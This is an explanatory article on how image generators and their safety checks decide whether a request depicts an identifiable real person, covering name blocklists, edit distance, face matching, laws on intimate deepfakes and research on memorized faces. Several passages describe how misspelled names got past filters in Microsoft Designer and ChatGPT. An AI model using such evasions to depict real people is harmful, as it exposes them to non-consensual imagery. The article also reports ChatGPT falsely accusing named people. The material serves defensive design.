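# How generative models judge whether a requested depiction targets an identifiable real person

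## What makes a real person identifiable in a depiction

Generative models can produce a convincing picture, video or written scene of almost anyone. Legislators and the companies that run the models restrict some depictions of real people. To apply these restrictions, a system has to judge whether a request or a finished image concerns an identifiable person, meaning a particular real individual whom someone could recognise from the depiction, its text or its context.

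Suppose an image generator receives requests from four users. The first names a sitting senator and asks for an image of them asleep at a desk in the chamber. The second uploads a photo of a neighbour and asks for an image of him in handcuffs. The third gives no name or photo, but asks for an image of the woman who runs the only pharmacy in a certain small town, drunk behind the counter. The fourth is a novelist who wants a cover portrait of a detective who exists only in the manuscript.

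The senator, the neighbour and the pharmacist are real people, and the detective is fictional. The senator is a public figure, someone widely enough known that a model may have learned their name or face in training. The neighbour and the pharmacist are private individuals, whom the model has not learned to recognise. On its own, the model can probably draw the senator, but it cannot draw the pharmacist and will make up a woman instead. People in the town may still take this woman for the pharmacist if the caption mentions the pharmacy.

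Many targets of "nudification", the use of AI to remove or alter the clothing in a picture, are private individuals. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine et al., 2026) cites a study of nudification on the message board 4chan in which 55.8% of targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

A system that handles these requests has to decide whether each one targets a particular real person and whether the requested content is acceptable.

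The sleeping senator is plainly an identifiable real person, so the decision depends on the content, which many people would call ordinary political satire. The detective is invented, but the picture can still break a rule if the novelist wants a crime scene gorier than the service allows. Sometimes identity alone decides the matter. A service may permit nude pictures of invented adults, but the same picture of the neighbour, made without his agreement, is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual or nude imagery of a real, identifiable adult made or shared without consent. Mai and colleagues describe an investigator who finds an AI-generated intimate image on a suspect's device and cannot tell whether its subject exists. In a jurisdiction that bans possession of NCII, possessing the image is an offence only if the subject is a real person.

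Identity matters much less in some areas. Mai and colleagues point out that some legal definitions of child sexual abuse material do not require a real child, so a wholly synthetic image can qualify.

Identity and content should be treated as separate questions because their errors need different fixes. If a generator refuses the sleeping senator, it may have identified the senator correctly but applied too strict a content rule. This is over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the system's own policy allows. If it draws the drunken pharmacist, the content rule may be fine, and the system may have failed to detect that the description matched a real woman. Loosening the identity check would be the wrong fix for the refusal. Tightening the content rule would be a poor fix for the missed identification, since it would also stop novelists from writing about drunk pharmacists. Consent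 is part of the content question, but no one can check for it without first knowing who is depicted.

### Four kinds of evidence, from prompt to output

A name, a description, a photograph, or the output's resemblance to a real face can be evidence that a request targets a real person. Each becomes available at a different point between the prompt and the finished picture.

A name is the easiest identifier to test. An input check, which examines the prompt and any uploaded image before generation, can compare the prompt's words with a blocklist, a stored list of names or phrases that trigger a refusal or a rewrite. In a rewrite, the system automatically edits the prompt before passing it to the model, for example by replacing a senator's name with "a middle-aged politician". Alternatively, a safety monitor, a separate model that checks requests or outputs against a written policy, can assess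 whether the name belongs to a real person.

A blocklist of names can't match a person who is only described. If a request describes someone as the pharmacist at "the only pharmacy in" a particular town, recognising the pharmacist takes knowledge of the town, which neither the generator nor the monitor is likely to have. A monitor can at most detect that the wording seems to single out one person. It would be much better at recognising a head of government described by office and country.

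The neighbour's case is different again because the user supplies his features in a reference photo, an image for the model to edit or imitate. The model can therefore depict him even if its training data included no pictures of him. An input check can usually detect a face in a photo, but it is much harder to establish whether the face belongs to the user, a neighbour or a character that another generator produced.

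A system can test resemblance only after it has generated an output. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) describes how a model that has learned from varied pictures of many people tends to produce averaged, indistinct faces, while one that has seen enough pictures of one person can place that person in new scenes. The ability to reproduce a particular person's face from their name is called identity memorization. An output check, which tests the finished text, image or video before the user sees it, can look for such a face by computing a face embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that images of the same person lie close together. The system compares this embedding with stored ones and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a set threshold. This works only for faces the system has on file. It might have the senator's, and it has the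 neighbour's if it kept the upload. It does not have the pharmacist's, which would not help anyway because the picture shows someone else's face.

A model can also produce a resemblance that nobody requested. The novelist's detective may come out as a lookalike, a face that closely resembles a particular real person without being that person. An input check would not have flagged the request, because nothing in it referred to a real person.

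European legislators described a similar sequence of checks when they banned nudification tools this year. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives examples of safeguards, including data cleaning and refusal training before the model is released, prompt guardrails at run time, and then output controls, content filters and procedures for acting on complaints.

### Counting the mistakes

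A check on identity can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is a request or image that the system wrongly judges to involve an identifiable person, or wrongly blocks. A false negative is one that does target a real person, or does break the policy, and gets through. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 target a real person, and its check produces these results (the numbers are invented):

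| | Check flags it | Check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets a real person | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not | 90 | 9,810 | 9,900 |
| Total | 170 | 9,830 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the check catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 80 out of 170, or about 47%. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the check correctly passed more than 99% of the harmless requests, because harmless requests are so much more numerous. Precision depends on the mix of requests, so a precision figure means little unless the mix is also known. If 1,000 of the 10,000 requests targeted real people and the check performed exactly as before on each type, precision would rise to about 91%.

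Precision is also easier to estimate than recall. Reviewers can estimate precision by checking the 170 flagged requests. To estimate recall, they must find the 20 misses among the 9,830 requests that nobody flagged, and a random sample of 500 unflagged requests would contain about one miss. A looser similarity threshold catches more real people but usually flags more strangers too, so it trades precision for recall.

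All of these figures depend on a rule for deciding which requests belong in the top row. The law is the obvious place to look for one.

### What the statutes say

Most of the recent legislation concerns intimate images, and the legislatures that wrote it did not settle on a common idea of identifiability.

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines an identifiable individual as someone who appears "in whole or in part" in an intimate depiction and whose "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic" is displayed in connection with it. The Act gives a unique birthmark as an example, so a picture can qualify without showing a face. A name in the caption is not listed, and the examples are all bodily, though a court could read it into "other distinguishing characteristic". For synthetic images, the Act adds the term "digital forgery", which means an intimate depiction of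 an identifiable individual, made by AI or other technical means, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not distinguish from an authentic one. Congress did not specify what this imagined ordinary observer knows, but an observer must have seen the person before to judge whether the picture looks like a photograph of them.

The Act makes it a federal crime to publish such an image or threaten to, but not to make one. A person who recognises themselves in an intimate image can also send the platform a signed request, and the platform then has 48 hours to remove the image. The person depicted identifies themselves in the request and includes a statement of good faith, so software doesn't have to identify them. A platform that removes an image in good faith isn't liable even if the image later proves lawful, so removal is the safer choice in doubtful cases.

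In England and Wales, the intimate-image offences depend on what an image appears to show, and they do not use the word "identifiable". The *Sexual Offences Act 2003* makes it an offence to share a photograph or film which "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state without that person's consent. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added offences, in force since 6 February 2026, of creating or requesting a "purported intimate image" of an adult. Such an image appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person, and appears to show them in an intimate state. Parliament did not state to whom it must appear so. It came close to doing so for age, by providing that an image counts as showing an adult if that is the predominant impression it conveys. The new sections contain no equivalent test for whether the adult is a particular person.

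The requesting offence applies whether or not anyone makes the image, so it is closer to an input check than any of the other laws. But it covers requests to other people, so typing a prompt into a generator probably falls under the creation offence instead. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has also made it an offence to make or supply a generator of purported intimate images. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use on people who had not consented.

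The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, in effect since 1 August 2026, is the most explicit about who must recognise the person. A person is identifiable if they or anyone else, even a single friend, can identify them from the image, or if personal information displayed with it, such as a name in a caption, identifies them. The image must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to that individual. The duty falls on whoever owns or controls the service, with a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The definition of "nudify" refers to an intimate part not shown in "an original unaltered image or video" of the individual, which fits an edited reference photo, but it is less obvious how it applies to a picture generated from a name alone.

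The European Union's ban, the newest of these rules, took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), Luiza Jarovsky, who writes a newsletter on AI law, quotes the ban as covering AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic" material showing the intimate parts or sexually explicit activities of "an identifiable natural person" without explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

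According to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, "identifiable" has the same meaning as in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. As adopted in 2016, the GDPR covers anyone who can be identified directly or indirectly, for example by a name, a location or physical features. Recital 12 of the new regulation requires a credible, lifelike depiction of the person's face, voice or body, but the depiction need not fully match how the person actually looks or sounds. A real face on an invented body is covered, but cartoonish or physically impossible bodies are not, nor is nude material that depicts no identifiable person.

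| Law | Who must recognise the person | Which features count | Must it look real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Not stated | Face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic, such as a birthmark | Yes, for digital forgeries: indistinguishable from an authentic image |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Not stated | None listed | Yes: it must appear to be, or include, a photograph or film of the person |
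| Minnesota's HF 1606 | The person depicted or anyone else | Anything in the image, and personal information shown with it | Yes: a reasonable person would believe the intimate part is theirs |
| EU ban | Not stated; the GDPR sense applies | Direct or indirect identifiers; face, voice and body for realism | Yes, but it need not fully match the person |

The differences matter most in cases like the pharmacist's. Suppose someone made an intimate picture with a face that the model invented, and put her name and shop in the caption. In Minnesota the caption seems to make her identifiable, although the reference to an original image might still defeat a claim. She is probably identifiable in Europe too, in the GDPR's sense of the word, but a picture with a different face may not depict her at all. The American federal definition looks hard to satisfy because none of the features shown are hers.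 In England the answer might depend on the viewer, because the picture would appear to be a photograph of her to a stranger who read the caption, but not to her customers. Courts may read these texts differently.

The NO FAKES bill, as introduced in Congress in April 2025, would give people a federal right over digital replicas of themselves. It would cover highly realistic computer-generated representations, intimate or not, that are readily identifiable as an individual's voice or visual likeness. S. 1837, which the U.S. Senate has passed, concerns intimate forgeries. Under that bill, a picture that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one would count as a forgery even if it were labeled or disclosed as AI-generated.

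Outside intimate imagery, the main American protection is an older one, the right of publicity. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Is This Real?* (2026), it covers unauthorised commercial use of a person's name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes, and states are now adding laws aimed at AI impersonation. Bariach and colleagues define a likeness as a visual depiction that sufficiently identifies a person and is likely to leave viewers unsure whether it represents them. They reviewed the leading cases and found no objective criterion for likeness. In one case, a man sued the rapper Cardi B because an album cover showed his back tattoo on a model whose face was not visible, and the court left the jury to decide whether viewers would confuse the two. They concluded from this case, and from suits over celebrity lookalikes in advertisements, that a consensus of viewers defines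 likeness.

### How similar is similar enough

A jury can apply such a standard because it judges one picture at a time, but software has to apply a rule to millions. After examining the law of England and Wales and of the United States, Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, concluded that existing guidance leaves gaps for such software. It does not specify how similar an output must be to a person before that person is identifiable, which features may be used to identify them, or whether automated tools need to reach the same decisions as a human investigator.

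When a user swaps a real face into a picture, or has the model repaint part of a real photo, the output may contain the person's likeness because it is made from their photo. If a user puts a neighbour's face on a picture of a man in handcuffs, for example, hardly anyone would dispute that the result depicts the neighbour. Wholly synthetic images are harder to judge because the model may reproduce a person's face completely, partly or not at all.

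Evidence collected by Mai and colleagues suggests that a similarity threshold is not a reliable way to decide whether a depiction shows an identifiable real person. One group of researchers compared synthetic faces with real training faces and found matches above the threshold in every dataset they tried. But some matches contained no visible face, and human reviewers disagreed about whether the faces in others were alike. The researchers argued that passing a threshold was not sufficient proof that a real face had leaked from the training data. A separate study found that human judgments of identity diverge from computed similarity, though it used test images made with older methods than those of today's generators. Features other than the face have been studied even less. Forensic examiners can identify people by skin marks, tattoos, and knuckle and vein patterns, but it is unclear whether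 anyone has tested how reliable these are in synthetic images.

European guidance could fill part of the gap. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission has opened a consultation, running until 8 January 2027, on draft guidelines for the EU ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent.

For anyone building a classifier, meaning software that sorts images into "shows an identifiable person" and "does not", this is a practical problem before it is a legal one. Developers train and test a classifier on examples that people have labelled, and without an official rule the labellers will use their own. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 generated pictures (the numbers are invented). Strangers who compare each picture with a photo of the supposed target find 80 of the 1,000 identifiable, including 60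 of the flagged ones. By their labels, the classifier has a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. Colleagues of the targets, who know their posture, hair and usual clothes, recognise 150, including 90 of the flagged ones. By the colleagues' labels, the same classifier has a precision of 90% and a recall of 60%.

The detector is the same in both cases. The colleagues' labels seem right under Minnesota's definition, since recognition by any one person suffices. It is hard to say which labels are right under the federal definition. The question is pressing under the EU regulation, which treats a provider's safeguards as adequate only if, among other things, they "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. To demonstrate this, a provider would have to count its detector's misses, and that count depends on who did the labelling.

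## Names, misspelled names and shared names

Labellers seldom disagree about whether a name identifies someone, even when they disagree about whether a face is recognisable. If a prompt gives a sitting senator's full name and mentions the Senate, nearly everyone would agree that it concerns the senator. But users misspell names, sometimes on purpose, and many people share the same name. Catching more misspellings usually means blocking more requests about other people with similar names.

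### From prompt to match

Suppose the sleeping senator is called Helen Marsh, an invented name, and a user types "HELEN Mársh asleep at her desk in the Senate chamber". A thorough check would normalise the spelling, find the personal names, compare them with a blocklist, work out who each name refers to, and then use a language model to judge the whole request. A simple filter may take only one or two of these steps.

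The system normalises the spelling by putting everything in lower case, removing accents and extra spaces, and replacing characters from other alphabets with the Latin letters they resemble. The prompt now contains "helen marsh". It makes sense to keep the original text as well, because an accent can distinguish two surnames and a capital can distinguish a name from an ordinary word.

Named-entity recognition software marks the parts of a prompt that refer to people. A cruder filter skips this step and searches the whole prompt for names on a list. If the list included someone named Will Rose, the filter would block a request for a poster that reads "Will rose petals fade?"

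The comparison with the blocklist can be exact, in which case it catches "helen marsh" and no other spelling. To catch misspellings, the system can also accept any name within a certain edit distance of a listed one. Edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one piece of text into another. A program computes it by starting with short pieces and extending them. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i letters of one name and the first j letters of the other, then

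D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, and D(i−1, j−1) + c

where c is 0 if the i-th letter of one name equals the j-th letter of the other, and 1 if it doesn't. The three options correspond to deleting a letter, inserting one, and keeping or substituting one. Turning a name into nothing takes as many edits as it has letters, which gives the program its starting values.

Here is how some prompts would compare with the listed name "Helen Marsh":

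| Name in the prompt | Edits | Whom the user means |
|---|---|---|
| Hellen Marsh | 1 | The senator |
| Helena Marsh | 1 | Someone else |
| Helen March | 1 | Someone else |
| Helen Marhs | 2 | The senator |
| Ellen Marsh | 2 | Someone else |
| Helen Walsh | 2 | Someone else |
| Hellen Marhs | 3 | The senator |
| Karen Marsh | 3 | Someone else |
| Helen Park | 3 | Someone else |

With a limit of one edit, the filter catches one of the three misspellings and also blocks the names of two unrelated people. Raising the limit to three edits catches all three misspellings but blocks the names of six unrelated people. In real traffic, false matches would probably increase faster than this, because the number of names within the limit grows steeply with each extra edit, while most typos affect only a letter or two.

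Matching names by edit distance is least reliable for short names. "Wei Lu", "Wei Liu" and "Mei Li" are each one edit away from "Wei Li", and all of them are ordinary names of different people. A sensible limit on the number of edits therefore increases with the length of the name. Such a limit can still miss legitimate variants such as "Mohammed" and "Muhammad", which are two edits apart and may be two ways of writing the same man's name in Latin letters.

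In January 2024, 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported that misspelled names had got past the filters in Microsoft's image generator, Designer. Microsoft responded in part by strengthening its filtering of prompt text, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

### Working out which person the user means

A match with the blocklist shows only that the prompt contains a listed name, or something close to it. Deciding which individual the name refers to is called entity linking. A linker takes the people it knows by that name and weighs two things: how often the name refers to each of them, and how well the rest of the prompt fits. In symbols,

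P(person | name, context) is proportional to P(person | name) × P(context | person).

"Michael Jordan" is the name of both a famous basketball player and a well-known machine-learning researcher. In an example with invented numbers, 90% of prompts with this name mean the player, 1% the researcher and 9% somebody else. A whiteboard lecture comes up in 0.1% of the prompts about the player, 20% of those about the researcher and 0.5% of the rest. For the prompt "Michael Jordan lecturing at a whiteboard", multiplying the two percentages for each gives 0.0009, 0.002 and 0.00045. The chance that the user means the researcher is therefore about 60%, against 27% for the player and 13% for somebody else, whereas a linker that considered only fame would choose the player.

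Private individuals fall into the 13%. A linker matches a name to an entry in a stored list, such as people with Wikipedia entries, and a user's brother-in-law named Michael Jordan isn't on it. Unless the linker has a "none of these" option, it will match him to the basketball player.

A system may correctly identify whom the user means, but the image model could still draw someone else with the same name. For example, a user might ask for a researcher at a whiteboard and get a player who shares the researcher's name, because the model learned to associate that name with the player's face. So a system may need to check both whom the user means and whom the model is likely to draw.

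A safety monitor can consider a name's spelling and the setting together. "Hellen Marsh" asleep in the Senate chamber is almost certainly the senator, while a "Helena Marsh" opening a bakery probably isn't. An edit-distance filter with a limit of one would treat both names the same way. The monitor does better here only if it has learned who the senator is, and it may not recognize one who took office after its training.

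### How a language model recognises a name

A language model has internal signals that track whether it has learned anything about a name, though it has no list of names to search. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for these signals in Gemma 2, a family of small language models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

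To read the models' internal activity, they used sparse autoencoders, which break it down into many separate features, each active on only some inputs. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known entities that did. Some features were active almost exclusively on known entities, and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. The features that separated the two most clearly were in the middle layers of the model and did so for all four kinds of entity. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-entity feature, but with one extra letter, "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-entity feature instead.

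The features also influence what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the smaller Gemma 2 model, it refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, many of which it would otherwise have answered with invented facts. The same intervention made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. In one example, strengthening the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

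Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, has a related mechanism. When a user asks it a question, features that lead it to decline to answer are active by default. Features for familiar names, such as "Michael Jordan", suppress them, while an obscure name such as "Michael Batkin" leaves them active. This suppression sometimes leads to a false answer. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is familiar enough to weaken the default, and the model credited him with a famous paper that other people wrote.

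Such a signal would be an unreliable name check, though reading it while the model processes the prompt takes almost no extra computation. It tracks whether the model can recall facts, not whether the person exists. The neighbour and the pharmacist from the earlier examples would count as unknown, and so would a name that a novelist has just made up. The known-entity feature responds to films and songs as well as athletes, so activity there doesn't show that a name belongs to a real person. A private individual who shares a celebrity's name would probably trigger it too.

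Asking the model directly may not help either. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models whether they were sure they knew an entity, the smaller model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Today's largest models have learned about far more people than Gemma 2 had, so fewer public figures would be unknown to them, but most private individuals still would be.

### What image models draw when the name changes

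Image models also draw faces differently for learned and unlearned names. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) try to detect this difference from the images alone.

The researchers started with about 190,000 English Wikipedia entries on people and used page views to measure fame. They drew a sample spread fairly evenly from the very famous to the obscure, and kept the 1,269 people who had a freely licensed photo with a detectable face. They then made an altered version of each person's name by replacing each part with a different one from the Wikipedia names that had the same first letter and the smallest edit distance. Jodie Foster became Jolie Fuster, and Diana Ross became Dyana Rossi. None of the altered names matched anyone among the 190,000, though some could still belong to people without an entry.

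Alper and colleagues generated four pictures for every name, real and altered, with each of four image models. The models were two versions of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL-Base and the faster SDXL-Turbo) and two of Flux (Flux1-Dev and Flux1-Schnell). The researchers scored how well a model reproduced a real person by averaging the similarity between the face embeddings of its four pictures and the embedding of the person's Wikipedia photo.

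The models tended to produce better likenesses of more famous people, with a correlation between fame and likeness of 0.36 to 0.53, depending on the model. Fame therefore accounts for only about 13% to 28% of the variation in likeness, so a blocklist of the most-viewed people would only roughly match the faces a model can reproduce. Each model would also need its own list. Both SDXL models drew the actress Casey Wilson fairly faithfully, with similarity scores above 0.37, while the Flux models drew generic faces and scored below 0.07.

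These scores require a photo of the real person. An auditor may not have one, and someone worried about their own likeness may not want to upload one. Alper and colleagues therefore devised two measures that use only generated pictures.

One is dispersion, which measures how much the pictures for a single name differ from one another. Let e₁, …, eₖ be the face embeddings of the k pictures, each scaled to length 1, and let ē be their average. Dispersion is

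δ = (1/k) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖².

If a model has learned a face for the name, it should draw roughly the same person each time, giving a low δ. If it hasn't, it makes up faces based on the sex, age and ethnicity it associates with the name, and these faces vary more. With four pictures, δ is 0 when the embeddings are identical and 0.75 when they are all at right angles to one another. The altered names had an average δ of 0.58 on SDXL-Base.

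The other measure, centroid similarity, compares a name with other names. Let ê be the average embedding for the name, rescaled to length 1, and let ê′ stand for the corresponding average for any other name in the dataset. Then

s = the largest value of ê · ê′ over all the other names.

A learned face should belong to only one name, which makes s low. Unlearned names tend to produce similar stock faces, so their averages lie close together and s is high. Measuring s helps when a model draws nearly the same face every time for an unfamiliar name, because someone using dispersion alone could mistake that face for a memorised one.

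Alper and colleagues tested how well the two measures together predicted likeness and separated real names from altered ones. They reported the separation as an AUC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen real name as more likely to be memorised than a randomly chosen altered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Model | Share of variation in likeness predicted (R²) | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half | AUC, less famous half |
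|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

For the least famous tenth of the names, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, close to chance. Models that had never learned those people's faces would produce this result, because the real names would be as unfamiliar to them as the altered ones.

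The likeness scores deserve some caution, especially across demographic groups. For 100 celebrities drawn by SDXL-Base, the scores' correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.56 overall, 0.74 for White people, 0.44 for Black people and 0.36 for Asian people. About three-quarters of the people in the dataset are White. On Flux1-Dev, the measures predicted likeness much worse for women (R² of 0.15) than for men (0.44), although real and altered names were about equally easy to separate for both. The dataset also doesn't account for public figures who share a name.

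Checking only the output image can miss an attempt to depict a real person. Altering a famous name by a few letters often gives a different face, so a user who types a misspelled version of the senator's name into a degrading scene may get a picture of a stranger, which a face comparison would pass. The prompt still shows whom the user probably had in mind, and the user can put the senator's name in the caption afterwards, so the text is worth checking even when the picture shows no likeness. It is less certain how often a misspelling changes the face. The altered names in *NAMESAKES* are other real names, and an ordinary typing error might leave the learned face intact more often. A system that corrects the spelling before it passes the prompt to the image model could also restore the likeness.

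The near-chance result is partly reassuring, because if a model can't draw an obscure person from their name, a request that contains only the name will not produce their face. The remaining risk comes from the caption, a detailed description or a reference photo. A provider could use the probe to find out which names make the model produce a consistent face, and base its blocklist on the results. The test takes from a few seconds to a few minutes per name on one graphics card, which is practical for an audit but slow for checking live requests. Alper and colleagues advise against treating it as conclusive for any single name. They also tested only open models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not apply to the best current generators.

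### Replacing the name

A system that finds a public figure's name can rewrite the prompt instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how this worked in an image generator that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. The chatbot expanded each request into a fuller prompt, and in doing so it also removed the names of public figures. OpenAI published three examples:

| Original request | What replaced the name |
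|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii, playing the ukulele | "A political leader" |
| LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby | "A professional basketball player" |
| Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit | "a well-respected elderly black politician" |

The rest of each scene stayed mostly the same. Some replacements reveal more than others: "a political leader" could be anyone, while the phrase for Mandela keeps his age, race, profession and reputation. An image model might still draw a famous person who fits such a description, and an early version of DALL·E 3 did sometimes draw public figures whom the prompt didn't name. In response, OpenAI added refusals, a longer blocklist and an output check for public figures, which together reduced such images to nearly zero in its own tests.

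Rewriting a prompt is milder than refusing it, but it can change the request without the user noticing. If the system replaces "Senator Marsh" with "a middle-aged politician", the picture no longer satirizes the senator. OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewriting may alter a prompt's meaning. The problem is worse when the system links a name to the wrong person. If a private individual named Michael Jordan asks for a birthday card with his name and a cartoon of himself, a rewriter that mistakes him for the athlete could put a professional basketball player on the card.

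Rewriting also depends on recognising the name. The rewriter can replace "LeBron James" with "a basketball player" because it has learned who he is, but it can only guess at a replacement for the neighbour's name.

### People who share a blocked name

In late 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the chatbot could not write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) described how it would begin an answer, delete what it had written and show an error message. The deletion partway through suggests that a filter was checking its output as it appeared. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that putting the name anywhere in a prompt also ended the chat.

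Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Some of these names had a plausible reason to be blocked. ChatGPT had falsely accused Hood, an Australian mayor, of bribery, and Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment. Blocking their names would prevent a repeat, but would also prevent true statements about them.

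Nobody outside OpenAI could say which David Mayer the filter was for, if any. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy, and later that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. One candidate was a theatre professor in Manchester. According to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, the professor had already suffered because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used "David Mayer" as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether there was a connection.

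ChatGPT's filter on the name "David Mayer" did a poor job of singling out one person. IFLScience confirmed that ChatGPT would readily repeat "David Meyer", so changing one letter was enough to avoid the block. The filter also affected everyone named David Mayer. A looser edit-distance limit would have caught the misspelling, but it would also have affected everyone named David Meyer. Reuben Binns, a professor of human-centred computing at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that systems need a way to make shared names unique, because "there's lots of David Mayers out there".

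OpenAI soon lifted the block on David Mayer, and ChatGPT began replying that the name could refer to several people and asking which one the user meant. The other five names still produced errors when Entrepreneur tried them. An image generator could ask the same question about Helen Marsh, or it could store "Helen Marsh, senator" on its blocklist and require some sign of politics in the prompt before blocking a request. The second approach would avoid blocking requests for other people named Helen Marsh, but it would let through a request from a user who wants the senator and types only her name.

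## Descriptions that give no name

A user can identify someone without typing a name. The pharmacist in the earlier example runs the only pharmacy in her town, and that detail alone identifies her. Most descriptions need several details to identify one person, and some long ones still fit many people.

### Counting the people who fit

Privacy researchers measure a description by the number of people who fit it, which they call k. Each new detail makes k smaller, and information theorists measure this narrowing in bits. A detail that fits a share p of the remaining people supplies −log₂ p bits, so one that fits half of them supplies one bit, and one that fits 1 in 1,000 supplies about ten. Singling out one person from the world's 8 billion or so takes log₂(8,000,000,000), or about 33 bits.

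Suppose a user names a town of 80,000 people and asks for a picture of a 52-year-old pharmacist there whose shop flooded in 2019. With invented but plausible shares, the details narrow the field like this:

| Detail | Share of remaining people who fit | People left | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 16.6 |
| Pharmacist | 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 10.0 |
| Aged 52 | 1 in 40 | 2 | 5.3 |
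| Shop flooded in 2019 | 1 in 2 | 1 | 1.0 |

The town supplies half of the information. The flood supplies only one bit because, by that stage, only two people still fit the description. Without the town and the age, the flood would supply far more, since few pharmacists anywhere had a flood that year.

A long list of facial features narrows the possibilities much less. Twenty independent features that each fit half of humanity supply 20 bits and leave about 7,600 people. Real features overlap (people with dark hair usually have brown eyes), so the true number would be higher. Administrative facts can narrow the possibilities much further. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate from 2000 that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together uniquely identify about 87% of the U.S. population.

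Because details overlap, each share in the calculation has to be the share among people who fit the details already counted. For a population of n people and details x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on,

k = n × P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

*Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a writer who mentions being autistic and having social anxiety. To estimate k, the number of people who fit the description, a language model assumed that 10% of people have social anxiety. The share among autistic people is about 50%, so the estimate was five times too small.

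The number of people a description fits, k, doesn't determine whether the picture will resemble a real person. A model may fail to produce a likeness even when the description fits only one person, and it can draw one famous face when the description fits thousands. Some prompts that describe no person still lead the model to reproduce a real one from its training data.

### One person fits

A few facts about a famous person's career can stand in for their name. In *Position*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this on about 300 celebrities from ten professions. They had GPT-4 write a short description of each, usually based on famous works or achievements, and gave the descriptions to six image models of the time. A face-recognition program then compared the resulting images with five real photos of the intended person.

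Recognisable depictions were much more common for some professions and models than others. For politicians, the rate ranged from 45% with DALL·E 2 to 78% with Stable Diffusion XL, and for poets from 13% to 50%. More famous people were recognisable more often. DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 generally produced recognisable depictions less often than Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Yang and colleagues attribute this largely to OpenAI's stricter privacy policies.

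The pharmacist can be described just as precisely, but the model can't draw her likeness. Her customers would recognise her only from the words, as readers recognise a real person behind a character in a novel.

### Many people fit, but the model draws a celebrity

A vague description can also produce a famous face, perhaps because that face appeared so often with similar words in the training data that the model defaults to it. OpenAI's testers found that suggestive keywords could have this effect in DALL·E 3, and a description of a film character may produce the likeness of the actor who played the part.

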